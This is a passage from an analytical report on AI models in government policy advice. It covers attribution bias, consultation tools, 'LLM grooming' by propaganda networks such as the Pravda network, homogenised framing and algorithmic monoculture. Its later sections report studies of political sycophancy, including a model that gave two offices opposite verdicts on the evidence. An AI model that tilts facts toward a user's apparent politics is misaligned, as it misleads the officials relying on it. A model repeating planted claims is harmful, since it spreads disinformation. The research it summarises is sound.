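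The test comes from 26 runs in which the philosopher Michele Loi, who worked with AlgorithmWatch, used one model to question another about German and Swiss policy arguments (*Epistemic Constitutionalism*, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4 answered in 15 runs and GPT-4o in 11. In the Swiss nuclear run, Claude rated the argument seven times in one conversation: 0.72 with no name attached, 0.72 for "policy researchers", 0.65 for a Green politician, 0.58 for the foundation, 0.70 for a minister from the liberal FDP, 0.75 for the think tank Avenir Suisse and finally 0.78 for KOF.

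Because Claude could see its earlier answers, the later ratings may partly be reactions to them. Loi stated that each rating had started afresh, but has since withdrawn this claim. When Loi gave the same model a very similar nuclear argument with German names attached, the model rated it 0.75 every time. Eight of the 26 runs produced identical ratings throughout. So the difference between 0.78 and 0.58 shows what can happen, but not how often it does.

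Loi then ran a larger, preregistered study. It paired each of six fixed texts with different sources. Two texts were on American AI policy, two on Germany's constitutional limit on debt and two on Swiss nuclear energy. This time each rating came from a separate request, which removed nearly all the complications of a shared conversation. The study collected 2,976 ratings from five chat models and one specialised evaluator.

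GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about national security an average score of 0.359 when it was attributed to Code Pink, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. A civil-rights argument scored about the same under both names, at 0.742 for Code Pink and 0.721 for the College Republicans. Code Pink's name lowered the score of only the security argument, which means that Sol's rating depended on how well the name fitted the argument. Three of the chat models showed gaps that varied by more than 0.05 in at least one Swiss and one German comparison, while GPT-4o and the evaluator stayed below that on every pair tested.

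AlgorithmWatch calls it coherence bias when a model rates an argument lower because it is out of character for its source. A human reader might well do the opposite. An anti-nuclear foundation that concedes nuclear power is needed risks losing donors and allies, so a reader may conclude that the evidence must have been strong to persuade it. Claude made the same kind of inference in one of Loi's runs. It raised its rating of an argument for loosening Germany's debt limit from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for fiscal strictness, and explained that the economic constraints must be severe to overcome his ideology. Users cannot easily correct for a model that can reason either way and has no stated rule for choosing.

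In the nuclear case, though, Claude was right to suspect that the foundation had not made the argument, since the testers had added its name. An official would want to be warned that a quotation looked misattributed, but Claude should not have let that doubt lower its score for the argument, which the false attribution did not weaken. Loi would have models judge separately whether the source really said something, whether the source is credible on the subject, and whether the reasoning is good.

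If officials ask models to rank submissions by strength, coherence bias would most disadvantage organisations that break with their own side, whose reports are often the ones a minister most needs to see. The size of this effect is unknown. Officials may seldom ask for scores, and the larger study did not include an unattributed version, so it is unclear whether the models marked down the unexpected source or marked up the expected one.

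An author's stated nationality can also affect how a model judges a statement. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models assess 4,800 statements while varying the stated author, collecting 192,000 assessments in total. According to Loi's account, one statement supporting Taiwan's independence received 85% agreement with no author given and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China".

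In *AI Models Rate ‘Right’ Think Tanks Lower*, Pinto, Gailes and Chew (2025) had five models grade 26 American think tanks. Centre-left institutions averaged 3.9 out of 5, left and centre-right ones 3.4, and those on the right scored lowest, according to The American Spectator's *Artificial Intelligence Requires Human Understanding*. The study came from the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank with an interest in the result. Without an independent measure of the institutions' quality, nobody can tell how much of the difference is prejudice. A low grade also doesn't establish that a think tank's reports appear less often when models answer ordinary questions.

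### What a consultation summary keeps

Public consultations are meant to bring in people with no other route to a minister, so omissions from a summary matter more there. The UK's Consult tool proposes a list of themes from the responses, lets officials change the list, and then assigns each response to the themes it fits. The result is a list of themes with the number of responses that mention each.

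The evaluations mostly measured how well Consult sorted responses into themes, either by comparing its assignments with those of human experts or by counting how often reviewers left its suggestions alone. Both measures are sensible, but they start from a list of themes and can't show what a different list would have brought out. Suppose some people object that a new benefit will cost taxpayers too much, and others that claiming it will cost them a day's wages. Both objections could fall under "concerns about cost". The checkers would agree with the tool because each assignment was defensible, but the minister would still miss the disagreement between the two groups.

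The philosopher Seth Lazar and others object that summarizing submissions involves deciding which ones count. In a consultation, one response that identifies a legal flaw can deserve more attention than 10,000 that share an opinion, but counting responses by theme gives more weight to the 10,000. Zaghouani adds that models may understate disagreement or amplify the dominant way of framing an issue, and wants every line of a summary to be traceable to the passages it is based on.

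However, officials with 50,000 responses have to summarise them somehow, and people do it inconsistently, as the experts who checked Consult did when they disagreed with each other. Human readers also decide which submissions count. The strongest reason to worry about Consult is that it makes it easy to leave most responses unread. Someone who has read 500 of them can tell a minister that an odd point kept coming up, even if it never became a theme.

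A fair test would hide a few unusual but important arguments among thousands of ordinary responses, then check whether they reached the final summary with Consult and with human analysts alone. None of the published evaluations described earlier did this.

### Writing for machine readers

Organisations that want to influence policy have begun to write for AI models as well as for people. On Think Tanks' *Making AI work for you* (2025) recommends clear headings, plain-language executive summaries and lists of questions with short answers. It also recommends publishing repeatedly on a few subjects, so that AI tools associate an organisation with those subjects. On Think Tanks, which supports policy research institutes, reported that AI summaries of its own work became more accurate when the originals had this structure, and that visits to its website from AI tools had doubled in two months.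 But it made no controlled comparison, and visits may have doubled because more people were using chatbots.

Others have similar ambitions. A post for the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to give where evidence suggests they will do the most good, is titled *The need to optimize EA content to show up in AI chats*. *EPR Public Affairs*, from the public relations trade site Everything-PR, describes what chatbots tell congressional staff and regulators as "the new front line of policy influence". This is evidence only of a market for services that try to shape those answers. An article in Times Higher Education advising academics on visibility predicts that work others already cite will become even more visible.

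There is better evidence that AI assistants can repeat a planted claim. Einarsson and colleagues describe a journalist who put a fabricated claim on a personal web page and found mainstream AI assistants repeating it as fact within a day. One case can't show how often this works, and an invented claim may have no competing sources, since nobody else has written about it.

Pro-Russian propagandists have tried the same thing on a much larger scale. The Pravda network copies material from Russian state media and friendly influencers onto well over a hundred websites in many languages, and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. It drew suspicion because it seemed to make little effort to attract human readers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported on research by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, and a warning by the American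 Sunlight Project that the network appeared to be targeting chatbots. People now call this practice "LLM grooming".

Later studies reached very different figures. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of successful grooming and attributed the references it did find to gaps in the available information. *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (InternetUA, 2026) reports a study by the British think tank Demos of claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) concentrated on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), written for NATO's communications research centre in Riga, studied answers about Latvia's parliamentary election.

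| Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network, 10 chatbots | About a third of answers repeated them |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked claims, four chatbots | 5% repeated disinformation; 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 answers from five models | About one in six supported the claims; 52% rebutted them |
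| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little mainstream coverage, two models | About 70% repeated contested or false claims |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | 18,263 answers about the Latvian election, four assistants | Cited hostile-state sources in 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the spread in results, though the studies also used different models and counted different things, and citing a hostile source is not the same as believing it. GDI looked for subjects where propaganda had the least competition and found the highest rate. In Latvia, results differed more than eightfold depending on the language of the question. The share of hostile sources did not rise before the vote, which suggests that the way assistants search mattered more than any last-minute campaign.

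Whether propagandists groomed the models or merely filled a gap may not matter much, because filling a gap is a way of grooming them. An official who asks about inflation will get an answer drawn from thousands of competing sources, but one who asks about a mining dispute in a small country may get the account of the only party that published one. A company or a campaign could do the same with any obscure regulation.

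### How officials chose before

Officials who don't use AI are selective too. New Welsh ministers in 1999 relied on people they already knew, and a busy official will usually open a two-page briefing before a 90-page report. Web searches were already narrow before chatbots arrived. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reviews studies that repeatedly found traditional search engines drew their news results mainly from a few popular outlets.

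Only 4.7% of the government documents in Overton, a large database of policy documents, cite any scholarly work, according to *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026). The share is 20.9% for intergovernmental organisations and 31.0% for think tanks. Many government documents are notices or forms that do not need references, and officials can use a study without citing it. Even so, a chatbot that attaches a few journal articles to every answer may show some officials more research than they saw before.

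People are also swayed by names. Loi cites an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans agreed more with harmless aphorisms when these were attributed to their own party's politicians. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), 505 people and three recent models judged comments that used faulty reasoning about news headlines. Labelling the comments as written by a person or an AI influenced the people more than the models. The labels didn't name political organisations, so the result doesn't contradict Loi's, but it makes it hard to assume that a human adviser would be fairer.

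A group that officials have overlooked can find out who is drafting a policy, ask for a meeting and complain to a member of parliament if it doesn't get one. If an AI model's answer leaves out the group's evidence, the group may never find out, and it can't ask the model for a meeting. But an official can easily ask a model who would object to a proposal and why, without embarrassment, and the answer might include a small charity's free report even if no one in the ministry had heard of the charity.

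We therefore don't yet know whether AI advisers widen or narrow what governments hear overall. Researchers could test this by giving officials the same policy question, letting half of them use a chatbot, and comparing which organisations, languages and kinds of evidence appear in the two groups' briefs.

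## Whether AI makes advice more alike

A chatbot could show each official a wider range of sources and still leave a government less well informed, if every official sees the same range. Suppose analysts in ten departments each need a list of options on homelessness. Without a chatbot, they would phone different people and read different reports. If all ten start from a chatbot's list, each may have more options, but a minister comparing their papers will find little in the second that was not in the first.

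### What counts as homogenised framing

Framing is how someone defines a problem, which options they list and which considerations they count. Homogenised framing occurs when many advisers converge on the same framing because they use the same or similar models. If they would have framed the problem the same way without the models, their agreement has another cause.

Advisers often agree because the evidence is clear. Ten advisers who all recommend replacing lead water pipes probably agree because lead is poisonous, and a minister should welcome their agreement. Similar prose also does not show that framing has been homogenised. Two briefs may share an opening paragraph and most of their headings while one recommends rent controls and the other recommends building more homes.

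Bias, where advice leans in one direction, is harder to tell apart from uniformity because the two often occur together. But a group's advice can have either without the other, and *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) found examples of each case by comparing 26 models with about 250 people on 25 questions. Each question asked for a number that would be legally reasonable, such as how many loud events a year a football field near a quiet neighbourhood should hold. Half of the models' answers to that question fell within 2 events of the middle answer, compared with 5 for people. The models did not tend to give higher or lower numbers than people, so their answers were more uniform but not biased in comparison.

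AI models' answers can be biased relative to people's without being alike. On how long the government can detain an immigrant before deportation, the models' median answer was 90 days and people's was 10, but the models' answers varied widely. On police traffic stops, the models' answers were both biased and more alike. Their median was 15 minutes, with at least half of the answers identical, while people's median was 12 minutes and their answers varied more.

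The models' answers clustered more tightly than the people's on at least 13 of the 25 questions, and were more spread out on at least five. They also tended to favour governments and companies. For example, the models' median answer let employers stop former staff from joining competitors for 12 months, twice as long as the people's. The answers were numbers given without any facts about the case, and an official would normally supply some. A minister who suspects that all her advisers lean the same way can allow for it, which she can't do for an option that none of them listed.

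### Which solutions drop out

The closest evidence on lists of options comes from *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026), which examines the solutions models propose for climate change and for poverty and homelessness. The paper covers eight families of models that anyone can download. For each family, it compares a base model, which has not yet had further training on sample answers and ratings, with a finished model of similar size and a larger finished one. It also tests a model specialised in climate questions and four cheap commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

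Peter and colleagues asked 29 models to describe, in one sentence, something like "the most promising concrete approach to resolve the climate crisis". They put each of 64 wordings of the question to every model 50 times, which produced 92,800 answers. Another model then picked out the key terms, which the researchers sorted into 48 topics. They labelled a sample of 12,000 terms using groups checked by hand, and used software for the rest. For poverty and homelessness, they compared the eight base models with the larger finished versions, which gave another 51,200 answers and 64 topics.

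They measured the narrowing in two ways. The first was how far apart the key terms were in meaning, on a scale where 0 means that every term is the same. For poverty and homelessness, this fell from 0.71 in the base models to 0.59 in the finished ones. The second was the change in the odds that an answer would mention a topic. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a topic in 10% of answers has odds of 1 to 9. The last column below shows what each change would mean for a topic that started at 10%, which is only an illustration because the real starting point varied by topic.

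| Solution | Subject | Change in odds | Share of answers, if 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | Climate | 45 times higher | 83% |
| Universal basic income | Poverty and homelessness | 27 times higher | 75% |
| Reskilling | Poverty and homelessness | 11 times higher | 55% |
| Nuclear energy | Climate | 7 times lower | 1.5% |
| Landlord reform | Poverty and homelessness | 22 times lower | 0.5% |
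| Pension reform | Poverty and homelessness | 27 times lower | 0.4% |

Peter and colleagues describe renewable energy as almost 45 times more likely to appear in the large finished models. That figure refers to the odds, but the share of answers in the illustration rises only about eightfold, which is still a very large change.

Social and political approaches to climate change, such as collective action, also became rarer, as did proposals to change the economic system. Peter and colleagues interpret this as a preference for technical fixes. That fits the poverty results less well, because universal basic income became much more common and is hardly a technical fix. A simpler explanation is that the finished models tend to give the answer people most often associate with a problem.

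Some features of the experiment probably exaggerate the narrowing. The question asked for a single best solution in one sentence, so a model would tend to repeat its most likely answer. An official who asked for ten options would see more of the others. The larger finished models differed from the base models in both size and training, so their figures combine two effects. Some models also misinterpreted the word "concrete", which appeared in every question, and one finished model answered that the best concrete solution for surviving climate change was a reinforced concrete structure.

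The base models are also an odd standard for good advice. One replied, "solve the economic system and you will solve the climate problem", which no minister could act on. Peter and colleagues accept that some narrowing is desirable, since the further training also removes toxic and irrelevant text. Their results show what that training changed, but not whether the finished models offer fewer options than a team of officials would.

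The commercial models mostly followed the same pattern, but they mentioned nuclear energy and carbon pricing much more often than the other finished models did, so a government that used them would have heard about nuclear power. The commercial models tested were fast, inexpensive versions from early 2026, because sampling the strongest models so many times would have cost too much. The stronger models may give different results.

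Peter and colleagues also had the commercial models list 15 ideas and make them bolder and more varied before answering the original question. This made the final sentences somewhat more varied, but changes to the economic system were still almost absent. The researchers didn't score the lists, which are what an official would probably read. In the one list they print, nearly all 15 ideas concern energy, buildings, transport or other infrastructure.

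### Whether different companies' models differ

British departments use chatbots from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. If these gave very different answers, the government would keep some variety without planning to. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) concluded that changing models makes less difference than one might expect. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as to write a motto or a product description. Software then converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

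The average similarity between different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Between DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, it was 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause because companies keep their training data secret, but they suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote.

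Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are bound to score low, since they have no subject in common. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the comparison with such answers as only a guide to the scale. Schaeffer's team instead looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. So two advisers who answer the same question with different proposals can easily look alike on this measure, and a score of 0.81 does not mean that their answers share 81% of their ideas.

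Some convergence remained after this correction. Pairs of answers in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas did. Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had reported two clusters of answers, in which time was a river or a weaver. In 750 new answers from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% compared time to a river. The rest used a wide range of less common metaphors, including sculptors, pickpockets, trains and candles. Some answers offered several metaphors. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

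Neither team asked people for metaphors, and many people might also have said "river". But the pattern of one dominant answer and many rare ones is useful for thinking about policy. An official who asks once will probably get the dominant answer. The rare ones are still available. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions reliably made answers more varied, but the official has to realise that there are other answers to ask for.

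### The choice of baseline

The dispute over metaphors is about what the answers should be compared with. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that this problem affects every claim that models agree too much. Researchers often use two models' accuracy to work out how much agreement to expect. If each model gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree 58% of the time (both right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%). Any agreement above this looks like evidence that the models are in some way copies of each other.

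But suppose half the questions are easy, and each model gets 95% of them right, while the other half are hard, and each gets 45% right. The models are still 70% accurate overall. They will agree on 90.5% of the easy questions and 50.5% of the hard ones, an average of 70.5%, even though their mistakes on questions of a given difficulty are unrelated. A researcher who ignored difficulty would wrongly attribute the extra 12.5 points of agreement to similarity between the models.

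Jo and colleagues made this correction for difficulty with real data, including 72 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Most of the apparent excess agreement shrank substantially, and in some cases it became slightly negative. But this does not show that the models were independent, because researchers usually judge a question's difficulty by how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the question simply looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models on their own, the models seemed to agree hardly more than expected. Their similarity appeared only when the analysis included other companies' models, which showed that the questions were not hard for everyone.

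They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement, so someone has to decide in advance which causes of agreement are acceptable. In a larger collection of 451 mostly open models, they did conclude that some shared behaviour was real, because the models grouped by developer rather than by the subjects they were good at.

The natural baseline for policy advice is what the same advisers would have written without AI. That advice might already be fairly uniform, because officials in one ministry often have similar degrees, follow the same guidance from the finance ministry and read the same few reports. A study that compared AI-assisted briefs with what completely independent advisers would write would find widespread similarity in framing, but much of that similarity would predate chatbots.

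### Ten advisers with the same mistakes

Uniform advice can be worse even when AI improves each adviser. Suppose ten advisers estimate how many people will claim a new benefit, and the minister uses the average. Let v be the variance of each adviser's error, which is the average of its square, and let r be the correlation between any two advisers' errors. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always make the same one. For n advisers, the error variance of the average is:

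v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

The formula comes from adding up the advisers' errors and dividing by n. The variance of the sum has n terms of v, one for each adviser, and n × (n − 1) terms of r × v, one for each ordered pair of advisers. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n².

Suppose that without AI each adviser's error variance, v, is 1 and the correlation between any two advisers' errors, r, is 0.1. The error variance of the ten advisers' average is then 1 × (1 + 0.9) ÷ 10, or 0.19. If AI halves each adviser's variance to 0.5 but raises the correlation to 0.8 because they all rely on similar models, the average's error variance becomes 0.5 × (1 + 7.2) ÷ 10, or 0.41. That is more than double the earlier figure, even though each adviser is more accurate.

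The ten advisers with AI are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones, compared with 5.3 before. A single adviser with AI has an error variance of 0.5, so consulting nine more barely helps, and consulting a hundred would only reduce it to 0.40. If each adviser's variance is 0.5, the panel does better than it did without AI only if the correlation stays below about 0.31. If the correlation reaches 0.8, AI would have to cut each adviser's variance to below about 0.23 for the panel to do better.

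These numbers are made up to show how the calculation works, and nobody has measured the correlation between real officials' errors with and without AI. The formula also assumes that errors are as likely to be too high as too low. If the models all share a bias, its square is added to the panel's average squared error, and adding advisers who use the same models doesn't reduce it. Ministers also don't usually average their advisers' estimates. They may follow the adviser they trust most, or a single odd estimate may prompt them to ask a question that exposes everyone else's mistake. In the second case, disagreement is more valuable than the formula implies.

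Most importantly, the formula applies to estimates of a single number. If ten advisers all leave landlord reform off a list of options, averaging their advice will not add it.

### The case for a shared algorithm

The philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan (2026) think that critics have exaggerated the dangers of relying on one system. Their paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, mainly discusses hiring. In that setting, algorithmic monoculture, a term borrowed from farming, means that every firm ranks job applicants with the same algorithm. Critics fear that an applicant whom the algorithm ranks low will be rejected everywhere.

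Hedden and Raghavan assume in their reply that firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill and that nobody can take two. Once one firm has hired the top-ranked applicant, the next has to choose from those who remain, so the runner-up at one firm may get a job at another. The same number of people will therefore be out of work whether or not firms share an algorithm. They then consider whether a shared algorithm is more likely to shut out an entire social group. It would be if it ranked all of the group's members at the bottom, but varied algorithms can also leave people jobless in many ways. For example, an applicant who comes second on every firm's list may get nothing. Hedden and Raghavan find no general reason to expect one system to exclude a particular group more than the other.

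They also argue that a shared algorithm need not take away people's control over their prospects, because it can reward things they can change, such as their education. When firms use different algorithms, applicants with the time and money to prepare for several tests have an advantage. A single test may be easier to game, but firms could make that harder by combining several measures into one score.

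Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. When firms use different algorithms, each makes its own errors and detects things that the others miss. They grant that this variety gives better results than a shared algorithm that is only as good as each of the varied ones. But they argue that the comparison is unfair, because a designer could combine all the varied algorithms into a single "ensemble". In their simulations, firms hired from 1,000 applicants using imperfect estimates of quality. An ensemble that averaged all the firms' estimates made the best hires, the varied algorithms did nearly as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did noticeably worse. They concede that an ensemble may not be practical, since somebody would have to collect what every firm knows.

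If two further premises hold, the damage is limited even without an ensemble. First, people's errors were already correlated before algorithms (hiring managers tend to overrate attractive applicants, for example), so algorithms may reduce variety less than critics suppose. Second, a firm profits by finding good applicants its rivals overlooked, which gives firms a reason to look for independent information.

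Competition doesn't always solve the problem. Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg had earlier shown that firms can each rationally choose a more accurate shared algorithm and yet hire worse people on average than if they had kept their own. The ten advisers above are in much the same position, since each is right to use AI. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work that found that when firms choose freely, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach, and the gap is usually much smaller.

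Some of this defence carries over to policy advice, but the argument about exclusion does not. That argument depends on each firm having to pick someone different, whereas ten advisers can all propose the same option. Hedden and Raghavan admit that their argument fails in such cases, and give the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor.

The argument about competition applies to some advisers, such as think tanks, which have a reason to offer ministers something different because they have little to sell if they repeat what a chatbot has already said. Officials who must finish a submission the same afternoon have no such incentive.

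A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, so it might act as an ensemble that combines their knowledge. But Peter and colleagues' comparison suggests that some of that variety disappears during the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. A model also can't combine information it never had, such as what a housing officer knows about local landlords. Asking several models and comparing their answers is another way to create an ensemble, but how much this helps depends on how independent the models are.

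The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling is that a shared system may stop people from learning. They imagine people choosing between two options with unknown benefits, always taking whichever has done better so far. If everyone sees the same record, a few early failures can put them all off the better option for good. If separate groups see separate records, bad luck in one group needn't affect the others. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, the separate groups are more likely to identify the better option.

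Similar advice matters less in hiring, because firms cannot all hire the same person and so have to try others. But every council in a country could adopt the same programme for rough sleepers, and nobody would then find out whether another would have worked better. This gives a government some reason to want variety, even if the programme the model recommends is the best guess on current evidence.

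The same trade-off between early performance and later variety appears when models learn from each other's writing. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, repeatedly trained small language models on text the models had produced. They either gave all the text to one model or divided it among 2, 4 or 16. The single model was best at first because it had the most data, but it then deteriorated quickly, and the group of four did best over ten rounds. Adding 10% fresh human writing each round slowed the deterioration but did not remove the advantage of variety.

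Those models were tiny by current standards, and developers filter their data much more carefully. Still, developers can easily collect government documents, so if officials publish reports that repeat a model's usual options, later models may learn that these are the options governments consider.

### Whether officials delegate the options too

All this evidence concerns what models write, which officials don't have to copy. The best evidence on finished work comes from programming. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where competitors try to make the best predictions from the same data. The programs dated from 2019 to mid-2026, both before and after AI coding assistants became common.

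Burtch first looked at how programmers choose a "seed", the starting value that programs using random numbers often need. For most purposes any number will do, but programmers had long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. About 42% of the programs that set a seed used 42 when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and almost 92% did by May 2026.

He then compared the programs within each contest by counting shared words and phrases in the code, and by using software designed to recognise programs that do similar things in different words. After ChatGPT's release, the wording of the code became steadily more alike, but the similarity of the approaches didn't change significantly. Most of the convergence was in variable names and the code for loading data and drawing charts. The choice of machine-learning method, which matters most for winning,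 didn't converge. The pattern held when Burtch looked only at people who had competed before ChatGPT, so a wave of newcomers can't explain it.

His explanation is that people specify what they care about and leave the rest to the model, so their own choices stay varied while the rest converge on the model's defaults. This would account for how AI could make writing more alike without making ideas more alike. It is also a reason not to treat repeated phrases in government briefs as proof that the briefs frame issues in the same way.

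The evidence that ideas did not change is a little weaker than the headline finding. When Burtch used a program to estimate how much of each contest's code came from AI, contests with more AI use had more similar approaches as well as more similar wording. The effect on approaches was about half as large, and it did not show up in his other measure of variety. Contests with more uniform entries also had larger drops in performance when the organisers tested the entries on data that competitors had not seen. Burtch treats this only as a correlation, but it is what we would expect if many competitors had relied on the same quirks in the public data.

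Whether AI makes policy papers more alike depends on which tasks officials do themselves. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) divides the help that models can give policymakers into collecting material, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting text. Of these, only drafting is mainly about prose. An official who delegates collecting and synthesising also delegates much of the framing, because the options and considerations in the policy paper will largely come from what the model found and how it grouped the material.

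Some ministers, including Peter Kyle and Karsten Wildberger, have already received options from chatbots, but the British think tank analysts surveyed in 2026 mostly developed proposals themselves. If Burtch is right, think tanks' reports may become similar in style but still differ in substance, while options papers from hurried departments may become similar in both.

Officials also have less incentive than Kaggle competitors to be original. Competitors win by finding something that others missed, and they can quickly check the leaderboard to see whether they have. An official seldom gets credit for adding an unusual option, and may have to defend it to a sceptical superior. It can take ten years to learn whether a policy worked, and nobody finds out how an option that was left out would have done. Burtch himself expects ideas to converge more in routine work where people have little reason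 to be original.

Researchers could use existing documents to check whether AI makes advice more alike. English councils, for instance, have to publish homelessness strategies, and hundreds of these address much the same problem. Researchers could compare strategies written before and after chatbots became common, measuring how similar the wording is and, separately, how much the options and reasons overlap. They would need to allow for changes in the law and central government guidance, which can make every council change its plans at once. Records of which councils used AI, and for which parts of the work, would help most, but few public bodies seem to keep them.

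## Advice that agrees with the person asking

A chatbot can give two officials the same list of options but opposite advice, if it recommends whichever option each already seems to favour. This tendency to shift answers towards what the user seems to want is called sycophancy. It is easy to confuse with good service, because officials are also supposed to adapt their advice to the minister they work for.

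### Serving a minister's aims

Officials need both neutral competence, the skill of assessing evidence in the same way for every government, and responsive competence, the skill of advancing the aims of the government in office. Suppose one transport minister wants more people to travel by train and the next wants to spend less on railways. A good official may recommend lower fares to the first and higher fares to the second, but should give both the same estimate of how many extra passengers a 10% fare cut would attract. Raising the estimate for the minister who likes fare cuts wouldn't serve her aims, because she can't pursue them with a wrong number.

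The same standard suits an AI adviser. Its recommendation can depend on the user's goals, but its account of the facts and the strength of the evidence should not. The distinction isn't always clear. A minister who cares most about rural areas has good reason to want figures on rural lines, and a model that puts those figures first is being responsive. If it also leaves out that hardly anyone uses those lines, it is being sycophantic.

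Timoneda explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) that the people who rate a model's answers for its developer tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training pushes models towards agreement as well as usefulness.

### One request for two kinds of advice

AlgorithmWatch's test with two emails about AI regulation required both kinds of competence in a single prompt. The instructions to be "maximally helpful to this recipient" and to help two political offices sharpen their testimony called for responsiveness, while the question of which position the evidence better supported called for neutrality. The model gave each office the answer that suited it. An experienced official could have sharpened both testimonies and still given both offices the same answer about the evidence.

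This is one example from a small set of tests, and AlgorithmWatch doesn't name the model or report how often the verdict reversed when the researchers repeated the request. The instruction to be helpful may also have contributed to the reversal.

The test is still relevant to ordinary government work, because some guidance for civil servants recommends adding context to prompts, such as which minister a paper is for. That context probably makes the answer more usable, but it also gives the model a clue about which answer the minister would like.

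### How far recent models bend

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a user's political identity from the effect of their stated opinion. The researchers asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items about American policy. Some prompts described the user's political type, such as "Committed Conservatives", some gave the user's opinion, and some included both. Three models, two of which were among the 13, then scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

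All 13 models shifted towards the politics suggested by a description of the user, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The models that shifted most in response to a description tended to shift least in response to a stated opinion, so testing only one of these responses would miss much of the problem. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 even moved away from stated opinions. When a user described as a committed conservative made a left-wing argument, the model's comment moved 6.9 points to the right. If a minister disagreed with her party on some subject, such a model could give her the party's usual view.

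Descriptions also changed the text less than opinions did. With neither a description nor an opinion, 18% of comments treated one position as the only defensible one. An opinion raised this to 38%, and a description to 30%. The share that left out one side's facts rose from 9% to 28% with an opinion and 20% with a description. These figures come from AI judges, whose scores matched human ratings only moderately well in a check of 100 comments.

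Fu and colleagues also assigned five of the models a political persona through the system prompt. This changed the models' starting position but barely affected how far users could move them. A ministry shouldn't expect a fixed character to make its chatbot harder for users to sway, although the researchers did not test simply telling the models to ignore who is asking.

Vocabulary can have a similar effect. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about contentious issues in the United States, Britain and Australia, using each side's preferred terms, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". On multiple-choice questions, changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 24% of pairs of questions for the seven models that anyone can download, and in 7.3% for the three closed ones. When the models answered in prose,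 the rates fell to 9.8% and 1.2%. This is fairly reassuring for governments that use closed models, since officials mostly ask for prose.

Telling the models the user's ideology had a more consistent effect. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, and as much as 1.48 for one of the downloadable models. The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects.

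How much a system agrees with the user also depends on the subject. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six systems available in July 2026. The scripted users revealed their views in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On climate change, four of the systems, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gave sceptics and believers almost identical answers. Grok 4.3 scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when given no information about the user, but 6.78 with strong sceptics.

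On abortion, a question that evidence cannot settle, the systems differed. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones, on a scale where 10 means abortion should be legal in all cases. Claude usually declined to take a position, but it took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else.

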